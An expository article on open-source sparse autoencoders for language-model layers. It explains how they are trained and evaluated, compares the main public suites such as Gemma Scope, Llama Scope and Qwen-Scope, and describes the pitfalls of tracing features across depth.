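# Open-source sparse autoencoders for language model layers and their use in tracing how features change with depth

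## What a sparse autoencoder extracts from one layer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. A language model computes long lists of numbers as it processes a word, and an SAE rewrites one of these lists as a weighted sum of a few components from a learned stock of thousands or millions. Many of these components respond to something recognisable, such as legal terms or the apostrophe in a contraction. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. Since 2024, several groups have released SAEs for every layer of openly available language models, and researchers use them to trace how a model's representation of a text changes from the first layer to the last.

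### The residual stream and its three usual sites

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The MLP maps the token's vector to a larger set of hidden units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and maps the result back to the original size. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

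Neither part of a layer replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this for layer i as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the attention output, m(i) is the MLP output, and r(0) is the token's initial vector. The running sum r is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. Whatever a layer adds therefore stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, and a feature can persist through many layers without any of them computing it again. The stream's axes also have no special standing. One could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices that interact with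 it to compensate, and get a model that behaves identically.

SAEs usually read activations at three sites in each layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a technical report on SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, defines the attention site as the joined outputs of all the attention heads (the parallel units inside the attention part), before the matrix that maps them into the residual stream. The MLP site holds the MLP's normalised output before it is added to the stream, and the residual site holds the stream after that addition. The first two sites therefore show one layer's own contribution, while the residual site shows everything that has accumulated so far. Because Gemma Scope 2 takes the attention vectors before they are mapped into the stream's coordinates, they cannot be compared directly with directions found in the stream.

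### Why single neurons can be hard to read

Neurons would be the natural units to study, but although some respond to one recognisable thing, many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but it can fit many more that are almost perpendicular. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in others. If each feature is rarely active, though, overlapping features are seldom active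 together, and a nonlinear function can filter out the faint noise. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using small networks trained on synthetic data. In one experiment, they trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles, but when they were rarely active, it fit in more by letting their directions overlap. They caution that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

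A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.7.

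In late 2026, researchers disputed the case against neurons as units of analysis. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay that presents its thesis as a working hypothesis, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a related model that routes each token to a few specialised sub-networks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those sub-networks, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model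 to 286,000 in the largest, so even a small share can leave many neurons to interpret.

Much of this dispute does not apply to the residual stream, because the results that favour neurons concern the hidden units inside the MLP. There the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which gives the coordinates a meaning. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for a model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The sets of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than the sets of MLP output coordinates, and with a better method of scoring importance, the hidden units matched SAE latents. The residual stream has no such preferred coordinates, so finding out what it holds after layer 12 requires finding the directions first, even if every neuron in the model turns out to be interpretable.

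### Rewriting a vector as a few latents

An SAE finds directions by learning to compress and rebuild. Let x be an activation vector with n numbers. The encoder turns it into a much longer vector f, and the decoder turns f back into an estimate x̂ of the original:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and σ is an activation rule that sets most entries of f to zero. Each entry of f belongs to one latent. A latent's encoder direction is its row of W_enc, which is used to detect it in x. The latent adds its decoder direction, its column of W_dec, to the reconstruction. The latents and their directions make up the dictionary, whose width is the number of latents, normally far larger than n. A latent is at best an estimate of a "feature", a property that the model is thought to represent, and McDougall and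 colleagues use the word "latent" to keep the two apart.

The width creates a problem that only sparsity can solve. With more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations rebuild the same x exactly. Training therefore minimises a loss with two terms, here in the early form that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used:

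loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to reconstruction accuracy.

In two dimensions, for example, a dictionary with latents along the axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), rebuilds the activation (3, 4) with latent activations of 3 and 4. A dictionary with a latent along (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds it with a single latent activation of 5, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both reconstructions are perfect, but the L1 penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the second if activations in that direction are common.

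The model itself may not use the diagonal. Suppose the horizontal axis stood for "red" and the vertical axis for "triangle", two features that the model handles independently, in a text full of red triangles. Training for sparsity would still favor a single "red triangle" latent, because one latent would be active instead of two. McDougall and colleagues list this as an open problem. Other researchers have seen SAEs learn spurious compositions of independent features in toy models, but nobody has established how much this happens in real ones.

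The rule σ determines which latents stay on, and the same example shows how the versions in use differ. If all three latents are in one dictionary and each encoder direction equals its decoder direction, with no offsets, the encoder computes scores of 3, 4 and 5.

The oldest rule, ReLU, sets negative scores to zero and keeps the rest. Here it keeps all three, so the reconstruction is (6, 8), twice too large. The L1 penalty makes training adjust the weights and offsets to lower the two unwanted scores, but it also shrinks the latent that should stay on. If only the diagonal latent is active, with value z, the loss is (5 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, z is 4.5 instead of 5. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives this shrinkage as one reason to replace the L1 penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest scores and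 sets the others to zero. With k = 1, TopK keeps the score of 5 unchanged.

TopK keeps the same number of latents for every token, whether the token is a comma or a rare surname. BatchTopK instead fixes the total for a whole batch, so with k = 32 and 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 32,000 largest scores, however they are distributed among the tokens. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule so that a token's code does not depend on the other tokens in the batch. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, learned during training. It leaves scores above the threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero, so a threshold of 4.5 on every latent in the example would keep only the 5. Its usual penalty is based on the number of active latents rather than the sum of their values. That number does not change smoothly with a threshold, so training relies on an approximate gradient.

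None of these activation rules is clearly best. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports better reconstruction than TopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and better results than JumpReLU at every sparsity setting on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK damaged the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the sparsest setting. McDougall and colleagues chose JumpReLU as a slight improvement on the alternatives. The choice also affects comparisons between layers. TopK fixes the same number of active latents for every layer, and even with the flexible rules, researchers usually set a target average. The number of active latents in a layer therefore partly reflects the researchers' settings.

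### Measuring a dictionary's quality

Three numbers usually accompany an SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so the axis code for (3, 4) has an L0 of 2 and the diagonal code has an L0 of 1. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than guessing the mean. For example, the shrunken value of 4.5 above has a squared error of 0.25, which corresponds to an FVU of 0.01 if activations lie at an average squared distance of 25 from their mean.

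The third measure is how much the reconstruction error increases the model's prediction loss. To measure this, researchers run the model on text, replace x with x̂ at one site, and let the later layers continue from there. The loss can rise even when the SAE reconstructs 99% of the variance, because the SAE may miss something small that later layers depend on.

That rise can look small or large depending on how it is measured. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. It scored 98.2% on a common scale where 0% means replacing the activation with zeros and 100% means leaving it intact. But zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any replacement looks good by comparison. With the SAE spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

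McDougall and colleagues found that the rise in loss was consistently higher for residual-stream SAEs than for attention and MLP SAEs, although FVU was roughly comparable. A likely reason is that an error in the residual stream affects the combined output of all earlier layers, while an error in an MLP's output affects only one contribution. This complicates tracing features through depth, because the residual stream is the natural place to do it. A feature that seems to vanish at some layer may still be present in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

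Good scores on sparsity and reconstruction error do not guarantee meaningful latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could store every activation as its own latent, with an L0 of 1 and no error, yet explain nothing. McDougall and colleagues write that the field has no consensus on a reliable measure of quality.

### How latents get their labels, and why labels can be wrong

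A trained SAE supplies directions and activations but doesn't name its latents. To name one, researchers collect the passages on which it fires most strongly and look for what they share. Because there are thousands of latents per layer, they use a language model to do this. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure from OpenAI in which the language model first describes the latent based on such passages. In a second prompt, it uses only the description to predict how strongly the latent fires on other text. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. For the first five latents of one early-layer dictionary, the scores ran from −0.11 ("actions performed by a subject or object") to 0.57 for a latent that responds to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names. The Gemma Scope 2 team used a simpler test, in which a model uses the description to sort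 passages by whether the latent fires on them.

Labels for latents tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" still scored well for it, because the scoring rewards covering true cases more than excluding false ones. Similarly, "apostrophes" would be a plausible label for three different latents in the dictionaries of Cunningham and colleagues, where one fires on some apostrophes, another on those in "I'll" and "they'll", and a third on those in "don't" and "won't".

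Labels based on input text can also miss what a unit does to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that promotes the token "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote one of the Gospels. An automated summary of the inputs that activate this neuron omits the name. One remedy is to label a latent by the tokens its decoder direction promotes, which *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls an output-based method.

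This weakness probably grows with depth. Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE latents had higher label scores than simpler decompositions, but that this advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last. They suggest that SAEs may work less well there, but also that late features are more complex and easier to explain by their effect on the output. So when a label changes between an early layer and a late one, the labelling method is one possible cause.

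*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that SAEs, like several other interpretability methods, can produce plausible-looking explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A readable label for a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that feature.

### Why latent 500 has no counterpart in the next layer

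To follow a feature through depth, a researcher needs dictionaries at many layers, and the standard practice is to train each one separately. Nothing in the loss fixes the order of the latents. Swapping latents 500 and 501, together with their rows, columns and offsets, leaves the SAE's reconstruction and sparsity unchanged. Latent 500 in layer 10 therefore need not represent the same feature as latent 500 in layer 11.

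The dictionaries of two layers differ in more than the numbering of their latents. Layer 11's dictionary may use three latents for what layer 10's dictionary represents with one, or it may have no latent for it at all. But if both dictionaries are trained on the residual stream, they describe directions in the same space. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output means roughly the same thing in most of them, which is some reason to think that directions in the stream keep their meaning. Some researchers avoid the mismatch by training one dictionary on several layers together (a crosscoder). Others model the computation between two points with a transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input.

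All of this concerns how features change with depth in a single pass through a trained model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys separately, under learning dynamics, how features form and drift over training checkpoints. McDougall and colleagues still list as an open problem whether separately trained dictionaries contain persistent features that can be matched across adjacent layers.

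## The public suites and how they were trained

Early SAE work on larger models usually covered only one layer, because training dozens or hundreds of SAEs takes far more compute than training one. Full suites are now available, but the comparisons researchers can make between layers depend on how each suite was designed, including which sites it covers and how many latents can fire.

### Suites that cover every layer

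In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) released 12 SAEs for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model that interpretability researchers had already studied closely. The post is informal and suggests projects for readers, including finding a way to automatically identify latents that track the same thing in neighbouring layers.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) moved to larger models and added the attention and MLP sites. Its main release has more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting the versions at different sparsity levels. It covers every layer of the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, but only three layers of the one with 27 billion. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) is a similar suite for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the model's 32 layers has SAEs at three sites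 plus a transcoder, all in two widths, for a total of 256 dictionaries.

Google DeepMind followed with Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with a wider choice of settings at four layers of each model, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through. The suite also includes transcoders and some dictionaries that span several layers.

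*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides 544 SAEs for seven models. They come in 14 groups, each with one SAE per layer at a single width and sparsity. Two of the seven are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. These models still have one residual stream vector per token, so an SAE can take it as input in the usual way.

Individuals and small groups added SAEs for newer models in 2026, but few of these releases cover every layer. *gemma-loupe* (Shaw, 2026) covers all 35 text layers of Google's Gemma 4 E2B. *60 Layers of Interpretability* (Kruger) covers all 60 layers of Gemma 4 31B, but labels only 50 of the 43,008 latents in each layer. *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* is adding SAEs for the chat version of E2B one layer at a time, as training finishes.

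Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, has less coverage. Decode Research's *Olmo-3 SAEs for use with the SAELens library* covers layers 4, 16 and 28 of the 7B model, and Neuronpedia's *Olmo-3-1125-32B* page lists an SAE by Bartosz Cywinski at layer 32 of the 32B model. Qwen 3.5 has more coverage because Qwen-Scope includes four of its models in full. Community releases for Qwen 3.5 include David Chanin's SAE at layer 11 of the smallest model, listed on Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.5-0.8B* page, and *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, which takes the MLP output of layer 16 as input.

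The table lists the main suites and three of the community releases. Dashes mark details to check in a release's own files.

| Suite | Models and layers | Sites | Width | L0 | Activation rule | Training tokens per SAE | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small SAEs, by Bloom | GPT-2 small, all 12 | Residual | About 25K | 12 to 71, depending on layer | ReLU | 300 million | — |
| Gemma Scope, by Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B (26) and 9B (42), all; 27B, three | Residual, attention, MLP; 27B residual only | 16K and 65K (2B); 16K and 131K (9B); 131K (27B); up to 1M at selected layers | Several per SAE setting | JumpReLU | 4, 8 or 16 billion | CC-BY-4.0 |
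| Llama Scope, by He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, all 32 | Residual, attention, MLP; also transcoders | 32K and 128K | 50 | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | — | — |
| Gemma Scope 2, by McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, all | Residual, attention, MLP; also transcoders | 16K and 256K; up to 1M at four layers | Targets of 10 and 100; 10, 50 and 150 at four layers | JumpReLU | — | CC-BY-4.0 |
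| Qwen-Scope, by the Qwen Team | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models (24 to 64 layers), all | Residual | 32K to 128K | 50 and 100 | TopK | — | Qwen's own |
| gemma-loupe, by Shaw | Gemma 4 E2B, all 35 | Residual | 49K | 100 | TopK | 1 billion | — |
| Gemma 4 31B SAEs, by Kruger | Gemma 4 31B, all 60 | — | 43K | 64 | TopK | — | — |
| Olmo 3 SAEs, by Decode Research | Olmo 3 7B, layers 4, 16 and 28 | — | — | 100 | BatchTopK | — | — |

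A release for a single layer cannot support tracing, however good the SAE is. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, for example, covers one layer of each model. If a latent for legal terms fires at that layer, a researcher with no SAE for another layer cannot tell whether the feature had been in the residual stream for ten layers or had only just appeared. A partial remedy is to measure how strongly activations at other layers point along the latent's direction, since all layers share the stream's space. This gives a curve for a feature the researcher has already picked, but it does not show what the feature came from or turned into.

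Dictionaries at three widely spaced layers are only a little better for tracing how features change. *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)* provides these for another Gemma 4 model. If a feature changes between layers 7 and 21, any of the 14 layers that write to the residual stream between those two points could have caused it.

### Collecting, shuffling and storing activations

To train an SAE, researchers run text through the model and record the vector at the chosen site for each token. The text usually resembles the model's own training data. Lieberum and colleagues used text from the same distribution as the first Gemma models' training data, and the Qwen Team used in-house pretraining data. Groups without access to such data use public collections. Bloom used OpenWebText, and He and colleagues used SlimPajama, a mix of web pages, code, books and papers.

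Gemma Scope trained its SAEs with 16K latents on 4 billion tokens, those with a million latents on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. The reports on Llama Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope give no token counts, so it is hard to tell whether a difference in quality between two suites comes from the method or from longer training.

Most groups discard the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. The Qwen Team also filtered out activations with extremely large norms, which appeared most often in two of the Qwen3 models and especially at the first token of a sequence. Because the reconstruction error is squared, a few such vectors could dominate the training. A trace that includes the first position therefore applies the SAEs to a kind of vector they were rarely or never trained on.

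Vectors from the same document tend to resemble one another, so training on them in order would give the SAE long runs of similar examples. Bloom kept a buffer of about 500,000 tokens, and refilled and reshuffled it whenever half had been used. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled in buckets of about a million activations. They suspect a perfect shuffle would not help much, but they did not check this systematically.

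Activations are also hard to store. In Llama 3.1 8B, according to He and colleagues, a token takes 2 bytes as text but about 8,000 as an activation vector (4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each). Lieberum and colleagues still saved their activations to disk, because they wanted to train many SAEs on the same data and estimated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. For Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer took about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project took about 20 pebibytes. Reading the data back was also a bottleneck. A single SAE on the 9B model needed more than a gibibyte per second, so several training jobs shared one stream of data. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2.

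He et al. avoided storing activations by generating them during training. The language model fills a buffer with activations, the SAE trains on half of them in random order, and the model refills the buffer. A single A100 graphics processor is enough to train an SAE on an 8B model this way. However, training a second SAE of a different width at the same site requires running the language model over the text again.

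The SAEs are quick to train by comparison. Lieberum and colleagues report 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations for an SAE with 131K latents on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day. Bloom needed three hours per SAE for GPT-2 small. An earlier version, with twice the latents and three times the text, took 20 hours and about $10 of computing. A full suite takes a lot of computing power because it includes many SAEs and requires running the language model. Gemma Scope used more than 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3.

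### Putting the layers on one scale

Activation vectors differ in length from layer to layer and from site to site, by several orders of magnitude in Gemma 2. This matters because the two terms of the loss respond differently to length. Suppose that every activation at some layer is c times as long, and that the latents' activations grow in proportion. The squared error then grows by c², but the L1 penalty grows only by c:

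c²‖x − x̂‖² + λc‖f‖₁ = c²(‖x − x̂‖² + (λ/c)‖f‖₁)

If a layer's activations are c times as long, its autoencoder trains as if the sparsity coefficient were λ/c. Activations ten times as long therefore make the sparsity penalty effectively a tenth as strong at the same setting.

Bloom's suite uses one L1 coefficient for all 12 layers without correcting for activation norm, and L0 climbs from 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9. After a reader, Georg Lang, pointed out the missing correction, Bloom updated the post to give it as the likely reason for the trend. Penalizing the number of active latents would make the problem worse, because that number does not grow with the activations at all. If the activations were scaled by c, the effective coefficient would be λ/c².

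Later suites correct for differences in the length of activation vectors. Gemma Scope (Lieberum et al.) divides all activations at a given site and layer by one fixed number, chosen so that their average squared length is 1. The same learning rate and threshold settings then work across sites and layers. Llama Scope (He et al.) does the same with a different target length.

Both groups undo the scaling in the published weights so that users can feed in raw activations. The latents' strengths are therefore in the model's own units. If a latent fires at 20 in one layer and its apparent counterpart fires at 60 in a later one, the feature may be no more prominent, because the whole residual stream may have tripled in size. Comparing strengths across layers requires reapplying the normalisation.

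### Initialisation and dead latents

Training usually starts with random decoder vectors, and each latent's encoder vector is set equal to its decoder vector. The two then change separately during training. He and colleagues give each decoder vector an initial length of √(2n/F), where n is the number of dimensions in the activation and F is the number of latents. At this length, if about half of the randomly oriented latents fire, their contributions add up on average to the original activation, so training starts from a reasonable reconstruction.

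A latent that never fires receives no gradient, so ordinary training cannot revive it. These "dead" latents waste width and can distort comparisons between layers, because two dictionaries of the same nominal width may have different numbers of working latents. In Bloom's suite, about 19,700 latents (80%) are alive at layer 0, and all of the roughly 24,600 are alive from layer 6 on.

One early remedy was to reset dead latents several times during training, but this made the loss jump each time and prolonged training. Bloom switched to "ghost gradients", an extra loss term that pushes latents silent for 5,000 steps towards the part of the activation the SAE fails to rebuild. After publication, a reader found an error in the code for this term. Bloom's follow-up tests showed that it had not been working as intended, and that halving the width had by itself left few dead latents in the later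 layers. The SAEs were still good, but the post's first explanation for their quality was wrong.

The later suites use other methods:

- He and colleagues let 4,096 latents fire at the start and reduce the number to 50 over the first tenth of training. In a test at layer 15, almost all latents were then active throughout training. Without the gradual reduction, latents stayed silent until about a third of the way through, though the final error was the same.
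- The Qwen Team add a small auxiliary loss, with a weight of 1/32, that gives dead latents something to learn. They report a negligible number of dead latents in almost all their SAEs.
- Lieberum and colleagues raise the sparsity penalty from zero over the first 10,000 steps. McDougall and colleagues take 50,000 steps.

### What Gemma Scope 2 changed

Gemma Scope 2 uses most of its predecessor's training method, including the same sites, learning rate and JumpReLU activation function. It changes how many latents fire, which ones fire, and what they learn to represent.

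The older penalty on L0 pushes the number of active latents down with a constant force. Where that number settles depends on how hard the layer is to reconstruct, so researchers have to try several coefficients to reach a given L0. McDougall and colleagues replace it with a quadratic penalty around a target L*:

λ · (2/L*) · (‖f‖₀ − L*)²

where ‖f‖₀ is the number of active latents. With a target of 100, the penalty pushes the number down when 150 latents fire and up when 50 do. For tracing, this helps to give different layers codes of similar density.

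They also penalise latents that fire too often. Gemma Scope had a cluster of latents that fired very often, and such latents tend to be harder to interpret. In a dictionary with 16K latents and an L0 of 100, the average latent fires on 0.6% of tokens. A strong version of the new penalty removed every latent that fires on more than 10% of tokens. This should make it easier to study which latents fire together, since a latent that is nearly always on fires alongside almost every other latent. But the model may have properties that apply to a large share of tokens, and the SAE then has to split them among rarer latents or leave them in its error.

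The third change, Matryoshka training, addresses two side effects of sparsity in wide dictionaries. In feature splitting, a general latent breaks up into specific ones, so that a punctuation latent is replaced by separate latents for commas, full stops and other marks. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but stops activating on some inputs it should cover. For example, the SAE can use one fewer active latent by leaving the punctuation latent off for commas if the comma latent's direction already includes what commas share with other punctuation. If this happens in layer 11's dictionary but not in layer 10's, a trace would show the punctuation feature disappearing on commas, although nothing in the model had changed.

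*Learning multilevel features with matryoshka sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes the remedy, which is to train several nested dictionaries at once. Written as a loss, it is

Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + sparsity penalty

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. The Gemma 4 E4B SAEs, for example, use m = 2,048, 16,384 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents must rebuild the activation without help from the rest. If the comma latent lies outside that group, the punctuation latent has to fire on commas after all. General latents thus tend to come early in the dictionary and specific ones late. In Gemma Scope 2, the early latents do fire more often, though not in strict order.

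McDougall and colleagues list it as an open question whether Matryoshka SAEs resolve feature splitting. Chanin, who has trained several sets of them for Gemma models, describes a competing problem called hedging in *A bunch of matryoshka SAEs*. A dictionary that is too small for all the features may blend correlated ones into a single latent. The small inner dictionaries are vulnerable to this, and in toy models, hedging and absorption pull the encoder in opposite directions.

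Finally, McDougall and colleagues finetuned a few SAEs "end to end", using the model's predictions as well as the reconstruction error. The loss is

(MSE + αβ · KL) / (1 + β)

MSE is the reconstruction error, and KL measures how far the model's next-token probabilities shift when the SAE's output replaces the real activation. The factor α rescales KL to the same size as MSE, so that β sets their relative weight. This finetuning favours latents that affect the output over those that only account for a lot of variance. Only some of the SAEs were finetuned this way, so a researcher comparing two layers should check that both SAEs were or neither was.

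### From base models to chat models

Most of these SAEs were trained on base models, which have learned only to continue text. People mostly use chat models, which developers make by training base models further. If a base model's SAEs also work on its chat version, researchers can trace features in the chat model without training a second suite.

SAEs trained on the Gemma 2 base models largely work on the chat models too. Lieberum and colleagues tested base-model SAEs on 1,024 responses from the 9B chat model and found that they raised the loss almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model. The gap in reconstruction error was larger. They suggest that chat training mostly re-weights existing features and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. However, the comparison somewhat favors the base SAEs, because the chat SAEs were trained on ordinary documents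 wrapped in the chat format rather than on real conversations.

He and colleagues found much the same for Llama 3.1 8B, except that the residual-stream SAEs at layer 31, the last layer, did clearly worse on the chat model. At layer 15, the wider SAE raised the loss by 0.162 on the base model but by only 0.090 on the chat model. They attribute the smaller increase to the chat tasks being less sensitive to errors, and do not take it as evidence of a better fit.

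SAEs trained on a base model can reconstruct the chat model's activations very poorly, as happened with Gemma 4 E4B. *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)* reports that on the chat model's activations, the base-model SAEs had an explained variance of −1,008 at layer 7, −268 at layer 21 and −69 at layer 35. Guessing the mean would score 0, so the error at layer 7 was about a thousand times worse than guessing. An error that large probably reflects a change in the length or offset of some activations more than a change in the model's concepts. Further training on chat activations raised the scores to between 0.81 and 0.87 at the same sparsity. Researchers should therefore check reconstruction on the chat model before trusting a trace from base-model dictionaries.

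McDougall and colleagues supply a chat version of every SAE in Gemma Scope 2. They finetuned each base SAE on the chat model's responses to prompts from two public collections of conversations. Each latent keeps its number, so researchers can directly compare latent 500, for example, before and after chat training at the same layer, which they cannot do between layers. Qwen-Scope has no such pairs, since it covers six base models and one chat model, Qwen3.5-27B.

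### Quality by site and depth

Bloom's figures for individual layers show how quality changes with depth in GPT-2 small. Without an SAE, the model's loss is 3.3.

| Layer | Latents alive | L0 | Variance explained | Loss with the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 12.2 | 99.15% | 3.32 |
| 3 | 86.3% | 25.8 | 96.97% | 3.48 |
| 6 | 100% | 49.7 | 93.90% | 3.44 |
| 9 | 100% | 71.1 | 92.05% | 3.45 |
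| 10 | 100% | 53.8 | 91.12% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 100% | 59.2 | 93.30% | 3.57 |

The later SAEs use more latents, which normally improves reconstruction, but they explain less variance. This suggests that the later activations are harder to compress. The SAE at layer 11 explains more variance than the one at layer 10 but degrades the model's predictions more.

In Llama Scope, the two measures also diverge with depth. From layer 7 to layer 23, the explained variance of the residual-stream SAEs rises slightly, from around 0.65–0.7 to around 0.7–0.75, while the increase in loss grows from roughly 0.1–0.2 to 0.3–0.5. These variance figures are not comparable with Bloom's, because Llama Scope divides the error by the average squared length of the activations rather than by their variance.

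The two largest reports of 2024 agree on how sites compare on loss, though their written conclusions differ. Lieberum and colleagues found the same ordering as in Gemma Scope 2, with residual-stream SAEs increasing loss the most. According to He and colleagues, their residual-stream SAEs generally do better than those at other sites on sparsity, variance and loss. But their plots show attention SAEs adding between about 0.001 and 0.01 to the loss, and residual-stream SAEs adding between about 0.05 and 2.

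SAE quality also depends on the input text. In Gemma Scope, residual-stream errors are close to zero for the first few tokens of a passage, then rise and level off. The SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings, probably because their training text was mostly English. Shaw gives a similar warning about gemma-loupe, which was trained only on English web text. Length is a smaller problem. Shaw and colleagues trained on passages of up to 1,024 tokens, and near the 8,192nd token the error was 12% higher and L0 had risen from 50 to 55.

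Settings seem to affect readability less than reconstruction. Human raters found little difference between JumpReLU, TopK and a third type of SAE on Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma Scope 2, raising L0 or width improved reconstruction but had little effect on automated interpretability scores. He et al. inspected some of Llama Scope's latents by hand and could not make sense of about 10% of them.

### Which comparisons each suite allows

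Uneven L0 is the most obvious obstacle. In Bloom's suite, a token has nearly six times as many active latents at layer 9 as at layer 0, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents six times as many features there. Part of the rise, though perhaps not all, comes from the fixed L1 coefficient. When McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries on several layers together, they normalised each layer separately and let the layers share a budget of active latents. The number per layer still rose through the network and fell near the end, much as in GPT-2 small.

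A fixed L0 makes the codes comparable in size, but if early layers need fewer latents than late ones, the same k may be too many for the early layers and too few for the late ones. A researcher can guard against this by repeating a trace at a second sparsity level. This is possible with Qwen-Scope's dense models, which have dictionaries of the same width at k = 50 and k = 100. For its mixture-of-experts models, k = 50 comes only with the narrow dictionary and k = 100 only with the wide one, so any difference between the traces could come from either sparsity or dictionary width.

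Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* model card recommends a medium L0, of 30 to 60, for most tasks, but Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs of that kind only at the four selected layers. Someone tracing features through every layer has to choose between a target L0 of 10 and one of 100. The card also gives ranges for its labels, such as 10 to 20 for "small", so two SAEs with the same label can differ in L0. Each SAE's configuration file lists the exact value.

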